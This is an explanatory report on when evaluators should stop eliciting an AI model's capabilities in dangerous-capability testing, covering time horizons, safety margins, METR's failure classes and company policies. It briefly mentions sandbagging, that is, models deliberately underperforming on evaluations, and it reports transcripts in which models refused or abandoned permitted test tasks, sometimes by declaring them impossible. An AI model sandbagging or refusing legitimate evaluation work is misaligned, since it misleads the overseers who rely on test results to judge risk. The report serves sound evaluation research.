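# When to stop eliciting an AI model's capabilities: trends, thresholds and the risk of stopping early

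## What elicitation is and why it has to stop somewhere

Capability elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a trained AI model to perform as well as it can. They rewrite its instructions, connect it to tools, let it use more computing power on each attempt, or train it a little further. Elicitation matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, in which AI companies and government institutes check whether a model could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Evaluators can always try another improvement, and they can't know how much it would add until they try it. At some point they have to stop and give a verdict on the model, and how far that verdict can be trusted depends on their reasons for stopping there.

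### What the test is for

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the usual evaluation into four steps. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm. They design proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act. They then try to get the model to do those tasks, and if it can, the developer has to act, for instance by holding back the release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes one such proxy for hacking, in which the model has to find a "flag" that evaluators have hidden in a target computer system. If evaluators cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, developers implicitly infer that it is probably safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state that inference and defend it.

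A *decision threshold* is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator must act differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its November 2025 coding model, as "High" in biology, which triggered a set of safeguards, and found that the model did not reach High in AI self-improvement. Tests are bad at establishing that a model falls short of a threshold, because that requires showing that it lacks a capability. If a model completes a task, it can do the task, leaked answers and grading mistakes aside. But a model may fail because it lacks the skill, because the prompt confused it, because a tool crashed, or because it refused on ethical grounds. A raw score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that supplied bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse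 code, which people discovered only after its release.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured performance and the performance it could reach with better elicitation. Some gap always remains. *Under-elicitation* means stopping while the gap is still large enough to cause a wrong decision, so a gap that is harmless for a model far below a threshold can be a serious problem for one just below it.

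METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests frontier models, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines for not simply testing a model as it comes. First, someone who steals the model, or downloads it if it is openly released, can modify it. Second, users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, and some will find things the developer missed. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that somebody has altered the model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability.

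Official definitions of elicitation already contain a limit of sorts. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, asks for an accurate measurement of the capabilities "that can likely be attained". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the work of nine countries and the EU, sets the target at "a level relevant to the evaluation objective". This gives evaluators a target when the risk is misuse by people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU code as requiring elicitation that matches what potential misusers could achieve. When the risk is that a model might act harmfully by itself, there is no human to match. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators would then have to get close to the true limit of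 the model's capabilities, and they see no way at present to justify a claim to have done so.

### The kinds of elicitation

METR's guidelines and UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* between them cover the main techniques:

- Prompting changes the instructions. An evaluator might add a line telling the model to split the problem into parts before it answers.
- Tools let the model act on something outside itself. With a command line it can run a calculation as code, where it might have got the answer wrong by writing it straight out.
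- A *scaffold* is the program around a model that lets it use tools and act in repeated steps. A simple one runs each command the model writes, returns the error message, and asks for the next command.
- Choosing among several answers exploits the fact that a model responds differently each time. The evaluator has it write ten versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most tests.
- More computing per attempt usually means a larger *token budget*, the amount of text, counted in tokens (word pieces), that a model may read and write in one attempt at a task. A model that ran out halfway through a long debugging job might finish it with twice the budget.
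- Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. A little of it will often remove a habit of refusing questions about, say, malware.

These techniques can improve a model's performance a lot. UK AISI cites research that found the improvement comparable to using five to twenty times more training compute. The techniques can also be combined, which creates more set-ups than any evaluator can try. Five prompts, four sets of tools and three scaffolds already make sixty set-ups, without varying the token budget or doing any training.

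Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities. If evaluators tune a scaffold on the same tasks they later use to score the model, the score rises for reasons that will not carry over to other tasks. UK AISI and METR therefore tune on one set of tasks, the dev set, and score the model on another, the test set.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An evaluator who stops too early may report that a dangerous model is safe, and the developer may release it without the safeguards that a correct result would have triggered. This can happen even to well-equipped teams. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most that a well-motivated actor could elicit.

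Stopping too late uses staff time and computing, and adds weeks of delay, to answer a question the evidence has already settled. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its elicitation procedure within a month. UK AISI's quickest automated tests take a few days and its deepest assessments several weeks. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, and that slow evaluations leave less time to fix the problems they find. Over-testing therefore carries a safety risk of its own. It also takes people away from other models. METR says it doesn't have the capacity for comprehensive coverage, and a May 2026 update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its main measurements, gave no result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

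### Method, tokens, runs

"When should we stop?" is really three questions, and an answer to one of them can easily pass for an answer to the others.

Evaluators have to decide when to stop improving the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning they use to elicit a model's capabilities. In its 2024 guidelines, METR recommends that they continue until they have dealt with every easily fixable failure on the dev set, and have either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the top five and then seen new types emerge. METR called these recommendations reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

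Evaluators also have to decide how many tokens to allow per attempt. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and saw only modest benefit beyond 5 million. That is a reason to stop adding tokens with that scaffold, though a different scaffold might make better use of them. Evaluators also can't rely on the model to decide when to stop. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities, agents sometimes judged a step impossible and achieved it later in the same run.

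Finally, evaluators have to decide how many times to run each task. A model's answers vary, so one run per task gives a noisy score, and more runs make it more precise. Pilditch, who works at UK AISI, wrote a program that stops repeating runs once the 97% credible interval around a score (the range that contains the true value with 97% probability, given the statistical model) is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. In nine trial settings, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs while barely changing the scores. When the measured success rate is below 1%, the program treats the interval as five times wider than it is, and so does more runs before stopping, because even a rare success is worth finding when the capability is dangerous.

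But repeating runs doesn't fix flaws in the elicitation method. If a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the task instructions, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of how well the model does with incomplete instructions.

### How a time horizon works

Most test scores are percentages, which are a poor measure of how far a model is from doing something dangerous. Much of the reasoning about when to stop therefore uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

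Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, worked the measure out at METR with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One asks which of four files is a shell script, and takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by writing custom code for a graphics chip, takes eight hours. Skilled people did most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length (for some tasks the researchers had to estimate it). Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

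p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. Success therefore declines gradually, with no abrupt drop at the horizon. If the factor is five, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 80% of attempts at twelve-minute tasks, 35% at two-hour tasks and 12% at ten-hour tasks.

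The name is misleading because agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person, as METR notes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. It also does not mean that the model can safely run alone for that long, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

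The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

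### The argument for stopping

The *required gain* is the factor, or the number of points, by which the measured score would have to rise to reach the decision threshold. The central argument for stopping is that evaluators may do so when the required gain is far larger than any that past experience makes plausible. They are then betting that the model's limit, which they have not found, is below the threshold.

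In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to keep itself running independently of humans, the two dangers it was checking for. The model would therefore have needed a horizon more than seven times the measured one to pose either danger.

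The usual way to judge whether a factor of seven is large is to compare it with the *model trend*, the rate at which the best measured score rises from one model release to the next. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, since an unusually hard batch of tasks lowers every model's horizon together. METR's report also gives a faster doubling time of four months, based on more recent models. A result is *off-trend* if it differs from what the trend predicts by more than the usual scatter. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on-trend by both measures. Seven times its horizon is nearly three doublings, which is about a year of new models at the faster rate and twenty months at the slower one. It would be surprising if a better scaffold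 achieved that in two weeks.

A large gain from further elicitation would be surprising given the trend in scores across models, but the trend cannot rule it out. An evaluator wants to know the *elicitation curve*, which plots one fixed model's score against the effort or computing spent on eliciting it. People often use the trend to predict this curve, because the trend has years of data behind it and each point on an elicitation curve takes staff time. But the two can behave differently, because the trend mixes the effects of better training and better scaffolds and doesn't measure how much a finished model's score can still change. That has to be tested on the model itself. METR, for example, tried two other scaffolds on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, including one of OpenAI's own, and both appeared to do worse than the one it had used. Such tests provide little evidence if the model is *sandbagging*,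 or deliberately underperforming.

Evaluators can also add a *safety margin* to the measured score to allow for gains from methods nobody tried, later progress and measurement error. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators should declare when they finish that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and believe their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

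## Fixing in advance how much elicitation is enough

Evaluators can't call a safety margin sufficient without knowing what it must be sufficient for, and they should settle that before they see any scores. Once a model has scored low and its release date is close, a small margin starts to look reasonable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that evaluators may choose tasks the AI system does badly on, possibly because of commercial pressure to deploy it. The same pressure affects the decision to stop eliciting, where it is harder to detect because outsiders never see the scaffold that a team decided not to build.

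A deadline sets when evaluators must report, but they also need a standard for how much elicitation is enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a deadline is a poor substitute for such a standard. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, called for evaluations every three months. In its online log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, and that it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

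### What to settle before testing

Evaluators need a threshold on a scale they can measure, but companies usually write thresholds in words. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon that "meaningfully" increases the harm they can do. Before testing for that, someone has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. Running the real experiment would be unethical, so evaluators might use a proxy, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen.

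Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a more convenient checkpoint for AI research capabilities. The company would rule out the dangerous levels if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, which is close to a time-horizon threshold. But a checkpoint set well below the dangerous levels only helps until models pass it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

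Evaluators also have to specify whose effort they are trying to match. An ordinary user can rewrite prompts and install tools that other people have published. A skilled criminal can write a custom scaffold and keep improving it for months. A state that has stolen the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which are needed to run or retrain the model) can fine-tune the model on secret data. The developer's own staff have the original training software and a great deal of computing power, and they are the right comparison when the concern is that the model could speed up AI research inside the company. The person who does the harm may not be the one who did the elicitation, since a novice can download a scaffold that an expert built.

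The next choice is how long the finding has to hold, because nobody can test continuously. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would fully retest a model after six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated, or after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A finding therefore had to hold up against about six months of new methods developed by others. For models with openly released weights, that period has no end date. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively take an open system offline, because people copy and redistribute it, so the argument for its safety has to cover a longer period.

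The remaining choice is what chance of being wrong to tolerate, and companies have mostly avoided giving a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies for the non-profit SaferAI. They found that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but they could not tell what probability of such harm it would accept. None of the twelve companies stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

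### The stopping inequality

With those choices made, evaluators can write down the condition for stopping:

measured score + further elicitation gain + progress over the period + measurement error < threshold

Every term is a logarithm, because improvements tend to multiply. If a better scaffold doubles a model's time horizon and a larger token budget doubles it again, the horizon is four times as long. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling counts as one unit, so evaluators can add the improvements together. The figures in this table are invented.

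| Term | What it covers | Invented value | In doublings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | The best result the evaluators got | 1 hour | 0 | Measurement |
| Further elicitation gain | What the matched actor could add with today's methods | ×2 | 1 | Judgment |
| Progress over the period | What new methods could add before the next evaluation | ×2 | 1 | Past trend and judgment |
| Measurement error | Chance variation in runs and tasks | ×2 | 1 | Mostly statistics |
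| Threshold | The horizon at which the developer must act | 16 hours | 4 | Policy judgment |

The left side comes to three doublings and the threshold is at four, so the evaluators may stop. Even if all three allowances were needed in full, the model would reach only eight hours, short of the 16-hour threshold. But if a colleague thinks an attacker could use today's methods to raise the horizon fivefold, rather than double it as the table assumes, the total becomes 20 hours and the same measurements no longer justify stopping.

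Percentage scores need converting first, for example to odds, since a score of 60% cannot double. A model that solves 20% of tasks has odds of one to four, and doubling those odds gives one to two, or a score of 33%.

The further elicitation gain is the hardest term to estimate because it comes from methods the evaluators did not try. They can shrink it by trying more methods. The progress term depends on what the finding covers. If it covers one released model, only later improvements in prompts, tools and fine-tuning count, because each new model will get its own evaluation. If it also has to cover models that the developer will train and use internally before the next round, the progress term must include the trend across models. At a doubling time of four months, that trend adds one and a half doublings in half a year. Under version 2.2, Anthropic measured accumulated elicitation methods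 in calendar time because, it said, it had no metric for their effect.

The allowance for measurement error covers only noise within the test, though it looks like the most scientific of the three. In METR's 2025 calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, the top of the uncertainty range was about 2.2 times the central estimate, or 1.1 doublings. If the tasks are a poor proxy for the real danger, the error could be much larger, and extra runs would not show it.

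The chance of error that evaluators will tolerate determines how large the allowances should be. Suppose each of the three allowances has a 5% chance of being too small. If their errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that the sum is too small is only about 0.2%, because all three rarely go wrong together. If the errors share a cause, that chance can be as high as 5%. For example, a team that doesn't realise how badly its scaffold suits the model will underestimate both what others can gain today and what they will gain over the next six months.

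### When another week is worth its cost

The inequality says nothing about what more testing costs. A second rule does, and it tells evaluators to continue while

(chance that more effort reveals a crossing) × (cost of missing it) > cost of the effort

Suppose a team could spend three more weeks on elicitation, and it judges that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be as bad as losing 200 weeks of work. If the team thinks the extra work has a 2% chance of showing that the model is over the threshold, it should continue, because the expected benefit is four weeks (2% of 200), which is more than the three it would spend. At a 1% chance, the expected benefit is only two weeks, so it should stop.

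The break-even chance is 1.5%, and no evaluator can tell 1% from 2% by intuition. Past cases don't help much either, because the difference would be one late discovery or two among 100 comparable models, and evaluators have far fewer cases than that. The figure of 200 weeks for the harm from a miss is just as uncertain. If that harm is set at 1,000 weeks, the break-even chance falls to 0.3%, and at 50 weeks it rises to 6%. Almost any figure is defensible for a catastrophe, and a large enough one would keep the team testing forever.

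The rule also has the perverse effect of letting weaker teams stop sooner. The chance that more effort reveals a crossing is the chance that the model is over the threshold multiplied by the chance that the team would discover it if so. If there is a 10% chance that the model is over, a team with a 20% chance of discovering it gets 2% and continues. A weaker team with a 10% chance gets 1% and stops, though the model is just as dangerous. A team can therefore have good reason to stop spending without having good reason to call the model safe. If the inequality still fails when the money runs out, the team can honestly report only that it could not rule out a crossing.

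Teams should also compare whole projects rather than apply the rule one week at a time. Setting up a fine-tuning run might take a month before it yields any result, and each week of that month would fail the test by itself. Failing to detect that a model has crossed a threshold matters little if the developer will treat the model as dangerous anyway. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) raised this precaution when the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model.

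### Whether to match the attacker or outdo them

Shah and colleagues say evaluators should aim to find the score a model could likely reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing as a motivated bad actor would use. They see no clear limit to that effort, because further improvements are always possible. They consider a stricter rule, under which evaluators put in more effort, adjusted for its quality, than an attacker probably would, but call it "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". They consider it an open question how much effort is appropriate.

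This argument is the cost rule without numbers. Trying to outdo an attacker at elicitation takes time away from building safeguards. The argument is much weaker for a model just under the threshold.

The strict rule also assumes that evaluators could outdo the attacker if they chose to. Goemans and colleagues doubt this for the most capable attackers. A state may, for example, have its own unpublished database of software vulnerabilities, and fine-tuning a model on better examples can improve its results. Evaluators can follow public leaderboards to keep up with new techniques, but some people who invent them have reasons to keep them secret. The strict rule may therefore be impossible to follow when the attacker is a state.

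Evaluators have some advantages. Shah and colleagues recommend testing a version of the model whose capabilities no safety measures are suppressing, so evaluators don't have to remove safeguards as an attacker would. Removing them is easy, though, as Shah and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning can readily strip current safeguards. A developer also knows how it trained the model. It is hard to say how far these advantages make up for a secret dataset. When the attacker is a state, working longer with public methods will not bring the elicitation-gain term close to zero, so evaluators have to add an allowance for the rest.

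### Setting the threshold low enough to absorb the gap

Goemans and colleagues build that allowance into the threshold. Their paper is a template for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Here, the argument is that an AI system lacks the skills to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Their worked example is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators use sets of flag-finding tasks to test whether the system raises the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. They start with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

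One claim in the template is that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model, and the work needed to support it depends on the attacker. Limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, but for a sophisticated one, evaluators should keep revising the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until spurious failures have disappeared and returns are diminishing. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. This stopping rule is qualitative, and its weakness is that it covers only approaches the evaluators know about, which excludes a state's private methods.

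Conservative thresholds are meant to cover those methods. In a made-up example, an apprentice solves 40% of the tasks and the developer sets the limit for an AI-assisted non-expert at 25%. A non-expert who stays within that limit is at least 15 points below the apprentice, so an attacker's private data would have to add at least 15 points to bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level.

This moves the elicitation gain from the left side of the inequality to the right. The developer commits to an allowance before seeing any results, and outsiders can inspect the figure. But the 15 points are still a guess, and Goemans and colleagues do not say how conservative the allowance needs to be. The developer also can't count the same 15 points twice, once for secret data and again for a year of progress. And a lower limit will subject more harmless models to unnecessary safeguards.

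The template also calls for a record of the elicitation. Independent reviewers should be able to read a report on the process and transcripts of individual runs, and developers can point to outside guidelines they followed, such as METR's, or to audits of their quality management. Good records can show that a team used known methods properly, but they are poor evidence about methods the team did not know about.

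### What companies and the EU require

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's original rules included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it replaced these fixed numbers with general requirements to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence.

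The old numbers had not worked well in practice either. Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on rough predictions. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but a rule about the share of compute had not ensured that it used even these techniques, the easiest to apply.

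Of all Anthropic's policies, the version in force from May 2025 until the February 2026 rewrite came closest to setting a stopping rule. Anthropic had to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This is the argument from required gain, with a default for when the argument fails. Anthropic did not specify how large an advance would have to be to count as surprising.

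Anthropic's current policy has no such test. It includes no required level of elicitation effort, no numerical margin and no rule for stopping. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and will publish a Risk Report every three to six months documenting its evaluations and their results. Outside review is required only in some cases, mainly when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

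The thresholds are more specific about which actor to match. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the actor is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. For automated AI research, one way for a model to cross the threshold is to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. That cost limit could also limit the token budget. If a model can do the work only at fifty times the cost of the staff, giving it more tokens will not take it over this part of the threshold, at least until prices fall.

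According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it plans to combine scalable evaluations with less frequent "Deep Dives". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists areas outside its main risk categories, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging, where the company is still developing its elicitation techniques. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A lower bound needs an added margin for capabilities that testing missed, but knowing that a result is a lower bound does not establish how large the margin should be.

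Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe matching each threshold to a concrete score and setting a pass mark that leaves a safety buffer, which developers express in effective compute or in months. The buffer gives the developer time to prepare safeguards, so it corresponds most closely to the progress term. In the same paper, they say that the right amount of elicitation is an open question. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind also looks beyond the tests at how much AI is already speeding up the company's own research, which could reveal a capability that the evaluators had failed to elicit.

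Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which gives the code legal weight. At least on the Future of Life Institute's reading, the code's standard of what "can likely be attained" establishes whose elicitation evaluators should match when the danger is misuse, but they still have to judge what is likely.

SaferAI's review, by Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve companies on how well they justify that their elicitation is comprehensive enough. OpenAI got 90% for setting out several strategies with nuance and expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft got 75%. Both acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantitative specifics. Five companies got zero. Scores were lower for accounting for how later improvements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, affect the assessment (the progress term). Anthropic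 and Microsoft led with 50%, and seven companies got 10% or less. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its evaluation methods.

Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored documents on whether commitments were present, not on how good those commitments were. They add that the scoring involved subjective judgment and that companies may not do what they write. Anthropic's 75% also predates its 2026 rewrite. OpenAI's 90% means that it explained itself well, but a company could do that and still stop eliciting too early.

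California's SB 53 may discourage developers from making precise commitments. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A violation would be much easier to prove if the framework promised three weeks of fine-tuning and a fourfold margin than if it promised significant effort.

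## Removing fixable failures before judging the model

A measured score depends on the evaluators' software as well as on the model. If the scaffold crashes in one run out of five, the score will be too low however capable the model is. When such a bug is easy to fix, fixing it is better than adding a safety margin. METR's guidelines, published in March 2024, are largely a method for separating these problems from limits of the model. They belong to an evaluation protocol that METR labelled version 0.1. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still referred readers to that protocol for testing agents.

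### A fair set-up

METR starts with basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses its tools and keeps working towards a goal. The scaffold should at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A team with several versions of the model or scaffold should use the one that scores highest. METR also sets a minimum token budget, worth twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.

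A team could keep improving this set-up for months. So that it doesn't have to, evaluators following the guidelines examine the model's remaining failures and judge which ones would be easy to fix with more work.

### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR sorts failed runs into three classes:

- A *spurious failure* has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a small change to the scaffold or a little training data removes it, and the same fix works on almost any other task. One example is a model that refuses a task on ethical grounds. Another is a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
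- A *real failure* has no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept, for instance, or struggles to use information it read earlier in the task.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for the task at hand that may not help, or may even do harm, on other tasks. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but if evaluators tell it to check less, it may make more mistakes elsewhere. Or a browsing tool may misread one unusual website, and a patch for that site does nothing for the next one.

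METR puts "real" in quotation marks because someone might be able to remove such a failure by designing and building a better scaffold.

Some failures are hard to classify as spurious or real. A failure caused by not knowing today's date is spurious, because one sentence added to every prompt would supply the date. If the model lacks a hint that only one task requires, the failure is real, because no single sentence would cover all the tasks. For bad habits, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise would notice and correct the mistake, and whether the model keeps erring in the same direction. Always underestimating how hard tasks are is a spurious failure, while misjudging how many tokens an approach will use, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, is a real one.

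### What evaluators may fix, and where

On the dev set, evaluators work on all three classes of failure. They fix or patch spurious failures and try to remove the rest by training the model or improving the scaffold.

The rules are stricter on the test set. Evaluators still correct spurious failures by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching it and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success, but they leave real failures uncorrected. They can either treat tradeoff failures as spurious and correct them on the test set too, or fix the main ones on the dev set and accept whatever failures remain.

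Teaching the model a technical concept because a test task required it would inflate the score, just as tuning a scaffold on the test set would. Fixing a prompt that cuts off the instructions would not, because the fix helps on every task.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five items for hands-on exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that might leave 25 for scoring, and at a success rate near 50%, chance alone would typically move the result by about ten percentage points. A team testing a model near a threshold therefore has good reason to reserve more tasks for the final score. METR (2024) kept its tasks entirely out of agent development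 when it measured how far it could enhance GPT-4.

### The stopping condition

METR allows evaluators to stop working on the dev set once they have fixed or patched over every spurious failure there and have addressed either every major type of failure or, if other kinds keep appearing, the five most important causes.

A team that meets this condition has good grounds to say that no known, easily fixed fault is holding its score down, but not that the model has reached its limit. "Addressed" includes unsuccessful attempts, so a team that tries in good faith to train away a reasoning error and fails has still addressed it. The top-five option limits how much effort a team must make. If new failures keep appearing after five fixes, a sixth might well raise the score again, so a team that stops there can justify its verdict only if the required gain is large.

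The condition also depends on which failures happen to appear on the dev set. A real failure that first appears on the test set stays in the results, even though nobody has tried to fix it.

METR had not confirmed by experiment that its classes are natural groups or that they respond to elicitation as it expected. If many "real" failures could be fixed with a week of fine-tuning, a team could follow every step and still leave a large elicitation gap. Real failures can also become fixable as methods improve. In 2024 METR listed difficulty compressing the history of a long task to fit the context window as a real failure, but this will have an obvious fix once somebody publishes a scaffold that does it well.

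### Ten failed runs

Suppose a model attempts 20 test tasks once each and completes ten, for a raw score of 50%. The evaluators read the transcripts of the ten failed attempts, which are full logs of what the model wrote and did, and rerun the tasks whose failures were spurious.

| What went wrong | Runs | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold cut off the end of the instructions | 2 | Spurious | Both succeed when rerun |
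| Model refused on ethical grounds | 1 | Spurious | Succeeds when rerun |
| Model submitted its answer unchecked | 1 | Spurious | Fails again, on a technical misunderstanding |
| Model ran out of tokens by checking every step | 2 | Tradeoff | Stand as failures |
| Browsing tool misread a website | 1 | Tradeoff | Stands as a failure |
| Model misunderstood a technical concept | 2 | Real | Stand as failures |
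| Model lost track of earlier information | 1 | Real | Stands as a failure |

The corrected score is 13 out of 20, or 65%. If the evaluators had counted all four spurious failures as successes without rerunning them, the score would have been 70%. If they had also treated tradeoffs as spurious and counted them as successes, it would have been 85%.

If the decision threshold is 80%, the raw score is two doublings of the odds below it, the corrected score is 1.1 doublings below it, and the most generous count is above it. Evaluators should therefore decide how to treat tradeoffs while they are still working on the dev set, as METR's procedure requires. Counting doubtful runs as successes is cautious and takes little work. If the model is still far below the threshold on that count, the team can skip the reruns.

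This much discretion could also help a team that wants a low score. METR treats a significant drop in score after evaluators remove or redo runs as evidence of gaming. It is stricter about discounting successes than about correcting failures. A team that suspects a success was spurious may alter the task and rerun it only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it significantly easier than before. An outside reviewer can read the test transcripts and check that every remaining failure has an explanation and is of a kind the rules allow to stand.

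### What transcripts can reveal

The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 hacking tasks and found problems that a pass rate can hide. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called some 60,000 times over 710 attempts. Three other models gave up on some tasks after an initial try, for instance by declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do next. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although it was set to "high".

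All of these could be spurious failures, but the researchers could not say how many more tasks the models would have solved without them, because they had not tested which problems different prompts or a different scaffold would fix. Reading transcripts shows evaluators what to fix, but they have to rerun the tasks to learn how much the fix helps. The reading can be cheap. The researchers spent about £300 in total using another model to scan ten failed transcripts from each of the nine models for ten telltale statements.

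### Warning signs

Each failure may look like a real limit of the model when read alone, even if the overall pattern suggests that elicitation is unfinished. METR expects success rates to be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and to fall towards zero on the hardest. In one illustrative profile from its protocol, a model solves 94% of tasks that take people several minutes, 50% of those that take a few hours and 10% of those that take a day. If a model failed a third of the several-minute tasks but solved some week-long ones, something other than difficulty would probably be causing the failures on the easy tasks.

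Another bad sign is a new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic agent skills, such as following instructions or using the required format for a tool. This is most likely because the fine-tuning or scaffold suits the older models better.

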